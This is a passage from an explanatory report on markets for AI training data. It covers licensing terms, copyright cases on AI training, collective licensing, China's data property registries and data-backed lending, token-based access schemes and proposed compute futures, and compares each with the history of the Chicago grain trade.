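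An auditor can check a dataset's cost against invoices and payrolls, but expensive data need not be more useful. Reddit's users wrote its posts for free, so the cost of gathering them is a poor guide to what Google would pay. Cost can also overstate value. If a company pays for labelling twice because the first batch was faulty, its costs rise, but nobody will pay more for the finished dataset.

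## Do standard licences work for data?

The Chicago Board of Trade's rules for futures left two traders little to settle except the price and the number of contracts. Companies that trade data usually negotiate everything. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call these deals "predominantly bilateral and bespoke", with terms that depend on the type of data, the buyer and changing law.

A standard data licence would have to fix at least eight terms. The examples below come from the deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list.

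| Term | What it must settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Which products may use the data, and whether they may reproduce it | Microsoft's licence for HarperCollins books limits word-for-word output |
| Training or retrieval | Whether a model may learn from the data, look it up while answering, or both | Amazon may use *New York Times* articles for both |
| Duration | When the right to use the data ends | News Corp's deal with OpenAI runs for five years |
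| Exclusivity | Whether the seller may license the same data to others | Reddit may; News Corp may not |
| Deletion | Whether the buyer must delete its copies, and what happens to models trained on them | Anthropic's settlement with authors requires deletion |
| Warranties | Who pays if the seller did not own the rights | SourceAudio sells "pre-cleared" songs |
| Audit | How the seller can check what the buyer does | Wiley allows use only in a controlled environment |
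| Remedy | What the seller gets if the buyer breaks the terms | Seldom made public |

In retrieval, software finds relevant documents and adds them to the user's question, so a model can use facts it never learned in training. Data Leverage Newsletter's *Almost Everybody -- Including Both Data Creators and AI Companies -- Stands to Benefit* argues that data policy debates give too little attention to the distinction between training and retrieval. It also warns that a licensed publisher can still lose money if readers get answers from a chatbot instead of visiting its site. A publisher that earns $1 million from a licence but loses $1.5 million in advertising as a result (invented figures) would have been better off refusing.

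One contract is unlikely to suit every kind of data. *From scraping to ethical sharing* (Constantin, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025), which followed a project that interviewed data holders, AI developers and intermediaries, names contractual complexity as an obstacle to licensing. It points out that a single dataset can fall under several European laws at once, as a copyrighted article does when it contains personal information. A market could still use several standard contracts, as the British corn exchanges did.

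### Free, priced and collective licences

The most successful standard data licences are free. Creative Commons and the Linux Foundation publish ready-made licences that anyone can attach to a dataset. With no price to set, the parties have nothing left to negotiate, but the people who made the data earn nothing from the licences. The audits of Hugging Face found that licence terms are often missing or wrong by the time a dataset reaches a model.

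Newer licensing schemes can include a price. Website owners have long used a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, which collect web pages, which pages to leave alone. Really Simple Licensing, a standard launched in September 2025, lets owners add a link to a licence that software can read. The licence can require credit, a subscription, or payment for each page a crawler copies or each time a model uses the page in an answer. Reddit, Yahoo and Medium were among the first supporters, but at launch no major AI developer had agreed to pay. The file cannot stop a crawler that ignores it. Constantin and colleagues found that such signals, including the rival formats ai.txt and TDMRep, still lacked a common standard in December 2025.

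Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, can enforce a price because crawlers' requests to those sites pass through its network. In July 2025 it began testing a charge for crawlers. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare replies with a "payment required" message and a price. The crawler receives the page only if it agrees to pay, and Cloudflare collects the money for the site's owner.

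A charge per visit is a crude substitute for a licence fee. If a site charges one cent a visit, a developer can copy 10,000 articles for $100 and train models on them for years. Fetching one article 10,000 times for a search assistant costs the same $100.

Under a collective licence, authors and publishers give their rights to one body, which sells a single licence to all their works and divides the income. In April 2025 Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency announced such a licence for training generative AI. Its American counterpart, the Copyright Clearance Center, had added AI rights to its annual business licence in 2024. Those rights let a company use licensed articles in AI systems for its own staff, which is much narrower than permission to train a model for the public.

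Dividing the income is the hard part of collective licensing. A body that licenses photocopying can survey which books people copy, but nobody can easily observe which books improved a model. Constantin and colleagues judge that tracing a model's output back to its sources is impractical at scale. A collective body would probably have to use a rough rule, such as paying the same amount for each title.

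Large technology firms have also begun to run marketplaces. Microsoft announced one in February 2026, where publishers set their terms and earn money according to how much AI products use their work. Microsoft is also a buyer there, for its assistant, Copilot. This conflict of interest resembles that of the grain elevator operators who also traded grain.

Deals between two companies were still prominent in late 2026. That October the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, told a New York court that "robust licensing markets" for AI training existed. It cited agreements including those of Getty Images with Perplexity, Universal and Warner with Stability AI, and the *New York Times* with Amazon. These deals are good evidence that AI companies will pay for content, but not that they will accept standard terms. The brief also cited Princeton University Press's partnership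 with Cashmere, an AI licensing company. That arrangement is closer to a shared sales channel.

### What can a developer take without paying?

An AI developer may be allowed to copy a book without a licence, whereas a miller who wanted wheat had to buy it. The price a developer will pay for a licence therefore depends partly on how it expects a court to rule. Suppose it wants 10,000 books and would owe $3,000 for each if it copied them without permission and lost in court. If it puts the chance of losing at 20 per cent, a licence saves it $6 million on average, before legal fees. If a new ruling raises that chance to 60 per cent, a licence for the same books saves it $18 million.

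American courts decide whether copying is "fair use" by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much was copied, and the effect on the work's market. On 29 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia became the first US appeals court to apply these factors to AI training. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the court ruled for Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, against ROSS Intelligence, a rival that had closed in 2021.

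*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how ROSS set out to train a search engine that would answer legal questions with passages from court opinions. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages graded from great to irrelevant. They based the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in an opinion. The trial judge found that they had copied 2,243 headnotes.

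ROSS argued that its users never saw a headnote. The appeals court answered that both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, so ROSS's use was "minimally transformative, at best". ROSS had taken less than a tenth of 1 per cent of Westlaw's headnotes, but it could have written its own questions from the roughly ten million court opinions it already had, and the court held that "ease is not a justification for copying". According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*, Thomson Reuters said it had refused to sell ROSS a licence, so a standard licence would not have helped.

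The decision has less bearing on chatbots than some headlines suggest. ROSS was building a direct substitute for Westlaw with a system that wrote no text of its own, and the licensing market was only one of the court's considerations. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, nonetheless takes the decision to mean that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case, but that lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in pending AI suits almost at once. Authors Alliance, a writers' group, calls the ruling a disservice to fair use in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026).

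### Does a lost licence fee count as harm?

The most important question for data markets is whether courts should count lost licence fees as harm. Copyright owners say that if some developers pay, a developer that copies for free deprives them of real income. Developers reply that this argument is circular, because an owner can claim a lost fee for any use, and the claim is sound only if the use required permission.

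The judge in a suit by authors against Meta accepted the circularity objection in 2025, but the appeals court in the ROSS case gave the licensing market more weight. Mills quotes the appeals court's finding that the market for licensing headnotes to train AI "is rapidly developing", even though Thomson Reuters was mainly using the headnotes to train its own products.

An older case suggests that collective licences can affect whether copying is fair use. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), which the Copyright Alliance cites, the federal appeals court in New York ruled against an oil company whose scientist had photocopied journal articles. The court counted lost licence fees as harm to the publishers, partly because the Copyright Clearance Center already offered a practical way to pay. A working licence scheme can therefore help rights holders in court before any AI developer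 buys from it. Developers have a reason not to sign training licences, since each one is evidence that a market exists.

The Anthropic settlement is weak evidence of the price of permission to train. In June 2025 a California judge ruled that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The judge also allowed Anthropic to buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. Under that ruling, a developer could lawfully train on a book for the price of one copy. Anthropic then paid $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle the piracy claims, and had to destroy the pirated files. Microsoft paid HarperCollins $5,000 a title for a licence, more than Anthropic paid for each book it had pirated. The comparison is imperfect, because the settlement gave Anthropic no rights for the future and spared it a trial at which damages could have been far higher.

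| Case | Ruling on training | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. ROSS | Not fair use, for a competing search engine | Upheld on appeal in September 2026 |
| Authors v. Anthropic | Fair use, but keeping pirated copies was not | Settled; final approval in July 2026 |
| Authors v. Meta | Fair use, on the evidence presented | Authors sought permission to appeal in June 2026 |
| Authors and newspapers v. OpenAI and Microsoft | None yet | Both sides have asked for a ruling without a trial |

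Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the 13 authors suing Meta based their request on the conflict between rulings. The OpenAI case could have wider effects because it combines a dozen lawsuits. Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026) counts 56 outside briefs that the judge accepted on 6 November. In one, a talent agency and a foundation concerned with consent argue that training licences are workable. Librarians' groups and Authors Alliance support OpenAI, while the Writers Guilds and newspaper groups support the plaintiffs.

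*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that publishers in the case assert rights in 10.8 million works. At $3,000 each, that would come to more than $32 billion, although a court would be unlikely to value a news article like a book.

In Europe, by contrast, a 2019 directive allows anyone to copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has opted out in a suitable way, such as machine-readable metadata. Owners cannot opt out of mining for scientific research. Constantin and colleagues find the opt-out hard to enforce, because it has no standard form and developers rarely disclose their training data. They add that the system gives owners no way to permit mining for a fee, and that European legislation gives no guidance on fair compensation. Owners who want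 to charge for mining therefore need a separate licence.

### Who gets paid?

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that only seven of their 24 deals paid the people who created the data. They say the other 17 rewarded only intermediaries, and name News Corp's journalists, Reddit's users and Wiley's researchers among those left out, but their table lists at least seven of those 17 as unclear, partial, variable or not applicable. One of the seven deals that paid creators is the Anthropic settlement, which came from a lawsuit, not a sale.

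Most creators who received a share had a contract or an organisation behind them. HarperCollins splits its fee equally with the author, so each receives $2,500 from a $5,000 licence. Journalists at *Le Monde* receive 25 per cent of its AI income, a share that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas attribute to union pressure. By contrast, Reddit's users had granted the company broad rights by accepting its terms of service, years before anyone offered $60 million a year for their posts.

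Farmers in Chicago complained similarly about the profits elevator operators made from mixing grain. In both trades the intermediary gained because it handled goods from thousands of small suppliers, none of whom could bargain alone. But farmers received the going price for their grade, whereas Reddit's users received only a free service. News Corp's journalists had already earned a salary for their work.

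### Bargaining together

Data from one person is usually easy to replace, which is the main argument for collective bargaining. Suppose the work of 10,000 translators adds $10 million to the value of an AI model, but losing any one translator's work would cost the developer only $50 because the others' translations are similar. A translator who bargains alone can ask for at most $50, but if all 10,000 bargain together and can withhold everything, they can ask for up to $1,000 each.

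Data Leverage Newsletter proposes that such groups become the main sellers of data, with standard contract templates and their own estimates of what the data is worth. It argues that many AI companies would gain too, because they also sell text that others can copy. In its example, an American laboratory risks losing $5 billion in contracts to a rival that trained a cheaper model on the laboratory's output. Stricter rules would cost the laboratory $2 billion in back payments and $1 billion for new data, but would save the contracts and leave it $2 billion better off. The example assumes that the rules would stop the rival. The newsletter concedes that any single company would prefer an exemption that let it take data for free.

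The group's bargaining power shrinks quickly if some translators stay out. If 3,000 of them refuse to join and their work alone would give the developer $9 million of the $10 million in value, the other 7,000 can ask for only $1 million between them, or about $143 each. Free material also weakens the group's position. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that public datasets compete with paid ones and hold down their price. A developer can also pay experts to write new material.

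Collective bargaining could also harm outsiders. Large AI companies can afford higher data prices more easily than universities, charities and new firms. Rules that make information exclusive also conflict with projects such as Wikipedia, which exist to let everyone use it. To address this objection, the newsletter suggests that communities should remain free to publish openly, perhaps with a legal category of material that anyone may train on. Independent sellers who agree on a price may also break competition law, unless they have an exemption or a regulator's approval.

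Chicago's history partly supports both sides. Farmers and merchants got rules that restrained the elevators, but through the state constitution, not by withholding their grain. Collective bargaining is most promising for work that developers still need and cannot yet copy, such as new journalism, private archives and commissioned expert writing. A group has little left to withhold when many companies have already collected its old posts, unless the courts decide that training requires permission.

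### Who could expel an AI developer?

By 1906 the Board of Trade could make even the elevator operators obey by threatening to expel them. No data association has comparable power, because AI developers do not need to belong to one. A licensing body can cancel the licence of a developer that breaks its terms, but this has no effect on a developer that never signed one.

Cloudflare has something closer to the power of expulsion, since it can block a crawler from many sites at once. But it cannot recover pages the crawler has already copied, and a determined developer can disguise itself. Brinsa recounts that one ROSS employee posed as an independent lawyer when asking about a Westlaw account, and another used a student account while hiding that he worked for a competitor.

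Courts can impose larger penalties, but lawsuits are slow and affect companies unevenly. When ROSS closed, five years before the appeals court ruled, it blamed the cost of the lawsuit, while Anthropic could pay $1.5 billion and carry on. In Europe, the AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs. The European Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement in Illinois was similar after 1871, when officials took it over from merchants.

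A Canadian lawsuit could give technical barriers more legal force. According to Mills, news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026 for collecting their articles in breach of their sites' terms and for getting around technical protections. If they win on the second claim, a developer that evades a site's charge for crawlers could owe damages even if a court considers the training itself fair.

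## Can a registry do for data what receipts did for grain?

A standard licence is worthless if the seller had no right to grant it. A registry could certify a dataset's existence, quality and title, as a warehouse receipt did for wheat, though these three facts don't matter equally.

A registry could help most with title, because nobody can tell from a file who holds the rights in it. Buyers can usually check easily that the data exists, because they can withhold payment until the files arrive. Quality is harder to check without agreed grades.

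### What a fingerprint proves

A registry can record a cryptographic fingerprint of each dataset, like the checksums in Croissant descriptions. A widely used method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing "hello" to "Hello" changes the start of the string from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. The same file always produces the same string, and nobody has found a practical way to make two different files that share one.

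Suppose a hospital wants to sell a table of 1,000 anonymised scan reports.

1. On 1 March the hospital calculates the table's fingerprint and sends it to a registry, which dates and publishes it. The registry's staff never see the reports.
2. In June an independent inspector examines the table, calculates its fingerprint again and signs a report that quotes it.
3. In September a buyer receives the table and repeats the calculation. If the strings match, the buyer has exactly the table that the inspector examined, and knows that it existed by 1 March.

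With matching strings, nobody has to inspect the table again, as Illinois's inspectors had to do with grain leaving an elevator.

But the fingerprint does not show that the hospital has the only copy, because every copy has the same fingerprint. It does not show that the hospital holds the rights either. An employee who stole the table could have registered it in February and would then have the earlier date. Nor does the fingerprint show that the data are accurate, because a table of random numbers would have an equally valid one.

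Comparing fingerprints cannot stop someone from registering the same data twice, because swapping two rows of a table changes its fingerprint but not its value. A table with 1,000 different rows allows 499,500 such swaps, so it could fill almost half a million entries, all with different fingerprints. To catch these near-copies, someone has to compare the data itself.

Constantin and colleagues mention CommonPool, an image collection in which researchers found identity documents and information about children, taken from public websites. A fingerprint could confirm that a buyer had an exact copy of CommonPool, but it would not reveal that the collection contained this material.

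### China's three rights

China is running the largest trial of data registration. A 2022 policy known as the Data Twenty Articles separated three rights: to hold data, to process and use it, and to market it. The policy avoided the question of who owns the data. *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a staff paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, compares this with urban land in China, which the state owns and leases out rights to use.

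The National Data Administration, a government agency founded in 2023, issued national registration guidelines, *数据产权登记工作指引（试行）*, in July 2026. Under these guidelines, the right to commercialise data covers selling it, licensing it, investing it in a company and pledging it for a loan. Several firms can hold the same right in the same data at once.

Suppose a taxi company and a mapping firm build a record of city traffic together, and their contract does not mention rights. Each may register the right to hold and use the record, and each may register the right to market it if the other agrees. Two valid certificates can cover the same right in the same data, whereas in Chicago a second receipt for the same 1,000 bushels was fraud. A buyer can learn from the certificate that the seller may sell the data, but not whether others may too.

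An applicant submits a description, a sample, and evidence of where the data came from. The registrar checks that the description is accurate, that the applicant obtained the data lawfully, and that the rights are clear. For purchased data, the registrar does this by reading the contract. A firm that collected public web pages automatically can register the right to hold and use them, but it can market a product made from them only if the product does not largely replace the original. The registrar posts the application for five working days so others can object, then issues a certificate that normally lasts up to five years.

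The registrar does not have to grade the data, and the applicant decides whether to supply a fingerprint. Without one, a buyer may struggle to confirm that the files delivered are the files registered. It is odd that fingerprints are optional, since requiring them would take very little effort.

The guidelines are stricter about the registrars. A company needs paid-in capital of at least 100 million yuan (about $15 million) to become one, and it cannot register its own data with itself. It must also pay for harm caused by any entry it gets wrong deliberately or through gross negligence. Illinois, by comparison, required elevator operators to post a $10,000 bond.

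The national system began a trial run on 11 September 2026 and displayed 56 certificates on its first day, according to the People's Daily's *全国统一的数据产权登记制度正式实施* (2026). The first registrars are the data exchanges of Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, and their certificates are valid nationwide. By the end of October, the Shanghai exchange had issued its first 15 certificates, for data on shipping, finance, farming and other subjects (National Business Daily, *上海数据交易所已核发首批15份数据产权登记凭证*, 2026). These numbers are too small to show whether the certificates make trade easier.

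An exchange that acts as a registrar has a conflict of interest, because wanting more data to list gives it a reason to approve applications. The guidelines forbid registrars from doing anything that compromises their impartiality. The People's Daily reports that the detailed standards for web-collected and derived data are unfinished, and that few reviewers know both data and law.

### Who should do the checking?

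Chinese lawyers disagree about how much a registrar should check. Shenzhen's rules, *数据产权登记管理暂行办法* (2023), left the real examination to outside firms, which reported on whether data was authentic and lawful. Zhang (2025), in *数据产权登记制度的体系化构建*, defends this division of labour and would have the registrar check only the paperwork, unless something is obviously wrong.

Deng (2026), in *公共数据资源登记的制度缺漏及因应*, considers a separate registry for public data and argues that checking paperwork cannot control the real risks. The national guidelines are closer to Deng's view, since they require the registrar to make a "reasonable and prudent" review and let it question third parties.

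Deng's position seems stronger on title. A forged contract can pass a check of the paperwork, and an outside firm that depends on applicants for business has little reason to investigate closely. But Zhang's division would probably be cheaper, and buyers will learn little from a registry that few companies can afford to use.

### The 48,000 earlier certificates

China's intellectual property office has run a different registration scheme since November 2022. It covers only data that has commercial value and has been processed by algorithm. Huang, Fan and Song (2026), in *Data as Intellectual Property*, report that 17 provinces and cities had issued more than 48,000 certificates by the end of 2025. The certificates had supported more than 15 billion yuan of licensing and financing. Zhejiang province had recorded 14.5 billion yuan by April 2026, so it seems to account for almost all of the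 licensing and financing.

In a survey of 1,049 registrants in Zhejiang, only 171 had made any commercial use of their registered data, and 129 of those had used it in their own products. Twenty-six had licensed it, 25 had used it to borrow, 13 had transferred it outright, and another 24 reported a combination of transfer and licensing. More than half of all registrants would have sold their data for less than 100,000 yuan (about $15,000). Many had registered to improve their reputation or deter copying, which a certificate can do without a sale.

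Certificates have helped in court. In one case, a Shanghai company had copied about 200 hours of recorded speech from a registered collection of 1,505 hours. The judges treated the certificate as initial evidence that the plaintiff had obtained the recordings lawfully and had a legitimate interest in them. They still needed another legal basis for awarding 100,000 yuan, and used unfair competition. The national guidelines do not add a right to sue either, a point China IP Law Update made about the draft in *China's National Data Administration Issues Draft Guidelines for Data Property Registration (Trial)* (2026).

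Zhao and Cheng (2026), in *數據知識產權登記的理論基礎與規範構造*, find that the local schemes behind the older certificates differ in what they accept, how they review it and what legal force their certificates have. Before 1857, Chicago's elevators had a similar problem because each applied the Board's classes in its own way. Huang, Fan and Song add that nobody has settled how the intellectual property scheme relates to the new national one. A company could presumably hold a certificate from each for the same dataset, so a careful lender would have to search both.

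### Fifteen years of exchanges in ten

Chinese officials built marketplaces for data well before they had a national registry. He and Arcesati (2023) count dozens of online exchanges founded since 2014. Guiyang, in the south-west, opened the first official one in 2015. In 2023, according to the Chinese government, the exchange's managers were aiming for more than 10 billion yuan of trade a year by 2025. A year later, total trade since the opening had reached only 5.4 billion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China's first big data exchange registers 5.4b yuan in transactions* (2024).

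The table combines the US commission's figures with Xinhua's total for Guiyang and two local announcements: the Qianhai Authority's *Data exchange inaugurated at Hi-Tech Fair* for Shenzhen, and the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing International Data Exchange Records Nearly CNY 10 Billion in Registered Transactions* (2025).

| Exchange | Trade in 2023 (yuan) | Running total (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
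| Guiyang, 2015 | 2 billion | 5.4 billion by August 2024 |
| Shanghai, 2021 | 1.1 billion | 2.5 billion by June 2024 |
| Beijing, 2021 | 2 billion | 4.5 billion by June 2024; nearly 10 billion by December 2024 |
| Shenzhen, 2022 | 5 billion | 1.1 billion at its inauguration in 2022 |

These totals may be unreliable. If they are right, Beijing's exchange traded more in the second half of 2024 than in all its earlier years together. The US commission warns that published totals conflict, and that it is often unclear whether they include deals that traders negotiated elsewhere and only registered at the exchange.

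The same problem affects the exchanges' share of the market. The commission, counting registered deals, puts it at under 5 per cent in 2021 and around 20 per cent in 2024. Officials estimated the whole market at more than 160 billion yuan in 2024, up over 30 per cent from 2023, and said trade on exchanges had doubled (Digital China Summit, *China's Data Market Transaction Volume Grew by Over 30% Year-on-Year Last Year*, 2025). That implies a market of about 120 billion yuan in 2023, of which the four exchanges in the table handled roughly 8 per cent.

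The Chinese market kept growing in 2025, when companies' sales of data products and services rose by 39.8 per cent, according to the state broadcaster CCTV News's *2025年我国企业数据产品和服务交易额同比增长39.8%* (2026). This figure includes sales both on and off exchanges. Most Chinese data is still traded directly between two companies.

### Why the early exchanges struggled

The first exchanges opened without settled rules for buying and selling data, and 24 of them agreed to align their product names, procedures and security measures only in May 2024. The large technology companies, which had some of the most valuable data, regarded it as a competitive advantage and stayed away. The US commission adds that they distrusted state-run exchanges after the government began a crackdown on their industry in 2020. As of 2023, government agencies and state-owned companies supplied most of the data sold at Guiyang.

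The remaining data was often poor. Local exchanges listed many duplicate or low-quality datasets, and 85 per cent of the data on open government platforms was incomplete in 2023. Buyers who found little of value stopped looking, which gave owners of good data even less reason to list it.

China Business Journal's *New Policy on Data Circulation Service Institutions Implemented* (2026) also cites high compliance costs and the difficulty of valuing data as causes. It describes a draft policy that would turn the exchanges from trading venues into "market operators", which set rules and establish trust. Making three of them registrars fits this plan.

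Chicago's Board of Trade was nearly deserted three years after it opened, so an empty exchange hasn't necessarily failed. But merchants came to the Board once they found it faster to deal in one room. An exchange saves a data seller much less time, because the seller and buyer still have to discuss how the data will be used.

### Borrowing against data

Data is weaker security for a loan than a warehouse receipt, because it has no daily market price and is harder to sell if the borrower defaults. Suppose a company borrows 1 million yuan against its right to market a dataset and then fails to repay. The bank can try to license the data, but another firm with a certificate for the same right can undercut it, and the borrower may have kept a copy.

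Few banks have made such loans. According to the US commission, the borrowers include local government financing vehicles, which are companies that Chinese local governments use to raise money outside their budgets. Many of these borrowers needed to make their finances look stronger, and new accounting rules let them add data to their balance sheets.

Investors put more money into data-backed securities, which are supposed to pay them from the income of a group of data assets. Issuers had sold 20 billion yuan of these by May 2026, compared with 5 billion in all of 2025. Most relied on other income for repayment. The first to rely on data alone, issued that May for 532 million yuan, had a guarantee from a state-owned financial company.

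In June 2026 the Chinese authorities stopped approving new ones. They objected to doubtful lending standards and to the many local financing vehicles that were using data to get around limits on their debt. People in the industry said the underlying data was unlikely to earn much. This is the clearest case so far of inflated data assets, and it involved misleading values more than false claims of ownership.

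The national registry opened three months after the halt. Borrowers can use its certificates in loan applications as evidence that they control the data, but the certificates would not have shown investors that the data could earn enough to repay them. The guidelines make applicants liable for harm caused by registering the same data repeatedly for improper gain, so the drafters evidently expected some applicants to do this.

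### Tokens for access

Ocean Protocol, a blockchain project founded in 2017, uses tokens to control access to datasets. The owner of a dataset issues tokens for it and sets a price. A buyer sends one token back, and the software releases the files after checking the payment on the shared ledger. The owner can instead keep the files and let the buyer's program run on them where they are stored, so that only the results leave. In 2022 Ocean added a second kind of token that represents the underlying rights in the dataset, and whoever holds it can issue the access tokens.

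The ledger prevents anyone from spending the same token twice, much as electronic warehouse receipts have one named holder at a time. But nobody has to inspect a dataset before issuing tokens for it. Selling the rights token transfers copyright only if the seller owns it and a contract says so. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, asks how the data exchanges proposed by the World Economic Forum could create a title that a buyer can pass on, when the first buyer can copy the data and sell it to several others.

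Sales recorded on Ocean are weak evidence of demand. From 2022 the project paid rewards linked to how much people spent on each dataset. This gave publishers a reason to buy access to their own data, a practice Ocean's developers called "wash consuming" and tried to limit.

Vana, whose users pool their personal data, does more checking. Before a pool accepts a contribution, software in sealed hardware can score it for authenticity, ownership, quality and uniqueness. These scores cover much of what a warehouse receipt does, but each pool writes its own test. An ownership test might show that a contributor controls a Reddit account, but not that the other people in the conversations agreed to a sale. Vana has shown that it can attract suppliers, with 140,000 people pooling their Reddit data, but this does not show that it can attract AI companies to buy from them.

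### Audits, refusals and summaries

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets to the papers and websites where they first appeared, recorded each licence and its conditions, and published the results in a searchable tool. The researchers found that many licence labels on Hugging Face were wrong. Their audit is more trustworthy than a publisher's own label because they had nothing to sell. However, a buyer who relies on a mistaken entry has no one to claim against.

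The group's second audit, in 2024, covered 14,000 websites that supply text to common training collections. In one collection, C4, more than a quarter of the text from the most important and actively maintained sources had become off limits to AI crawlers, mostly within a year. A provenance record needs a date because a website that allowed copying in 2022 may have forbidden it by 2024.

Opt-out registries record refusals. Signals such as robots.txt apply to a web address, so they don't cover a copy of a photograph on another site. A registry of works, such as Spawning's, can in principle cover every copy. But resizing a photograph changes its cryptographic fingerprint, so the registry has to match images by their appearance or list every address where they occur. A missing entry does not mean the author consents, because most authors have never heard of these registries.

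The European Union's AI Act instead requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template the European Commission issued in July 2025. Companies must name the large public datasets they used and describe their other sources. For data collected from the web, they must list the top 10 per cent of website domains by amount of content, or fewer if the company is small. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market in August 2025.

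If a developer copied text from 100,000 domains, the summary names 10,000 of them, and the owners of the other 90,000 cannot tell whether the developer used theirs. For works licensed from rights holders, the developer has to say only that it has licences and what kinds of content they cover. The summaries can help a large publisher decide whether to sue or negotiate, but they do not create a tradable title to a dataset.

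### Lists of firms

Some official registries list companies instead of data. Vermont passed the first American law requiring registration of data brokers, companies that sell information about people they have no direct dealings with. California, Texas and Oregon followed. California residents can also use one website to ask every registered broker to delete their data, and brokers have had to act on these requests since August 2026. The European Union keeps a public list of approved data intermediaries.

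Buyers can use these lists to find out whom to complain about, and regulators can use them to find out whom to inspect. But a registered broker can still sell bad data, just as a licensed elevator could hold spoiled wheat. The lists do not show which datasets a broker has, whether the data is accurate or who else has a claim to it.

### Where is the warehouse?

The 1870 register let anyone compare a list of the grain in each elevator with a list of the receipts against it. The newer schemes mostly provide only one of the two lists.

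| Scheme | What it records | Who checks | Nearest equivalent in the grain trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's national registry | Rights in datasets | Exchanges acting as registrars | The list of receipts, without the grain |
| Access tokens | The holder of each token | Software | Electronic receipts |
| Data Provenance Initiative | Sources and licences | Volunteer researchers | An outside audit of inspection certificates |
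| Opt-out registries | Works that owners withhold | Often nobody | None |
| EU training summaries | A model's main sources | The developer, under threat of fines | The list of grain, without the receipts |
| Data broker lists | Firms | State officials | Elevator licences |

China's registry comes closest, but it does not record licences. Suppose an owner promises to license a dataset to no more than 100 companies. If every licence had to appear in a public registry, buyers could count the entries and hold the owner to the promise. Shenzhen's 2023 rules had a category for registering licences. The national guidelines provide for first registration, transfer, amendment, renewal and cancellation, but not for licences, so a buyer cannot use the registry to learn how many others have bought the same data.

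None of the registrars stores the data, either. The nearest thing to an inspected warehouse is a host that keeps the dataset on its own computers and lets customers train or test models there. Such a host could let an inspector examine the whole dataset instead of a sample, a check that would have exposed Munn & Scott's false floors. It could also use the fingerprint to show that the data had not changed since the inspection, and it could count every customer.

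The host would need the same restraints as a grain elevator operator, because it could copy the data it was guarding or use it to train its own models. Operators who traded grain had a similar conflict of interest. The host would also still depend on contracts and registrars to establish title.

Buyers may be the larger obstacle. A company that trains a leading AI model usually wants the data in its own data centre, where it has the computers and can keep its methods secret. Once the data leaves its host, the host's records cannot show how many copies the buyer makes.

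## Could there be a futures market in data?

Chicago's merchants had grades, receipts and a busy cash market before the Board of Trade standardised futures. Data traders have agreed on much less. Several exchanges are trying to list futures on computing power, which AI companies buy in bulk, as they do data. Their difficulties suggest the problems a data contract would face.

### What a contract needs

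Most new futures contracts never attract lasting trade. In the 1980s the economists William Silber, Lester Telser, Dennis Carlton and Deborah Black studied why some survive. Their work points to five conditions:

- A large cash market, because most hedgers are people who already buy or sell the goods.
- A price that varies. Nobody pays to insure against a price that stays put.
- A standard unit whose price moves closely with the prices hedgers actually pay.
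- Many traders on both sides, so that no one can set the price and anyone can get out quickly.
- No close substitute that hedges the same risk more cheaply.

Telser compared a forward contract to a cheque, whose value depends on the person who signed it, and a futures contract to a banknote, which can pass between strangers.

Black's work helps to explain why good contracts can fail. In an invented example, a barley contract would remove 90 per cent of a merchant's price risk and a corn contract 80 per cent. But few people trade barley futures, so getting in and out might cost him three cents a bushel, compared with a quarter of a cent for corn. He may well choose corn, which leaves the barley contract with one fewer trader.

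### Bandwidth and mortgages

Around 2000, traders tried to turn bandwidth, the capacity to send data through telecoms cables, into a commodity. In December 1999 the energy company Enron announced a trade in a standard unit, one month's use of a fixed-capacity line between New York and Los Angeles. But a line between one pair of cities could not simply replace a line between another pair. The large telephone companies owned much of the capacity and had little to gain from a public price. Cable owners had also built far more capacity than customers needed, so prices collapsed and many potential hedgers went bankrupt. Enron failed in December 2001, and bandwidth trading never grew into a lasting futures market.

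A contract can also fail after years of success. In 1975 the Chicago Board of Trade launched futures on mortgage securities guaranteed by Ginnie Mae, a federal agency. The futures traded heavily at first, but by the late 1980s hardly anyone used them. Johnston and McConnell (1989), in *Requiem for a Market*, blamed the delivery rules. Sellers could choose among securities with different interest rates, and they delivered the cheapest. The futures price came to follow those securities instead of the new mortgages that lenders wanted to hedge, and the lenders turned to Treasury bond futures, which were a good substitute.

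### A month of one chip

AI developers rent graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run their models. In August 2026 CME Group, which now owns the Chicago Board of Trade, announced futures on the rental price of two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the newer B200. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) gave 5 October as the first trading day, subject to regulatory review. Each contract would cover 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for a month. Traders would quote a price per hour, so a one-cent change would move the contract's value by $7.30. They could trade contracts up to 36 months ahead.

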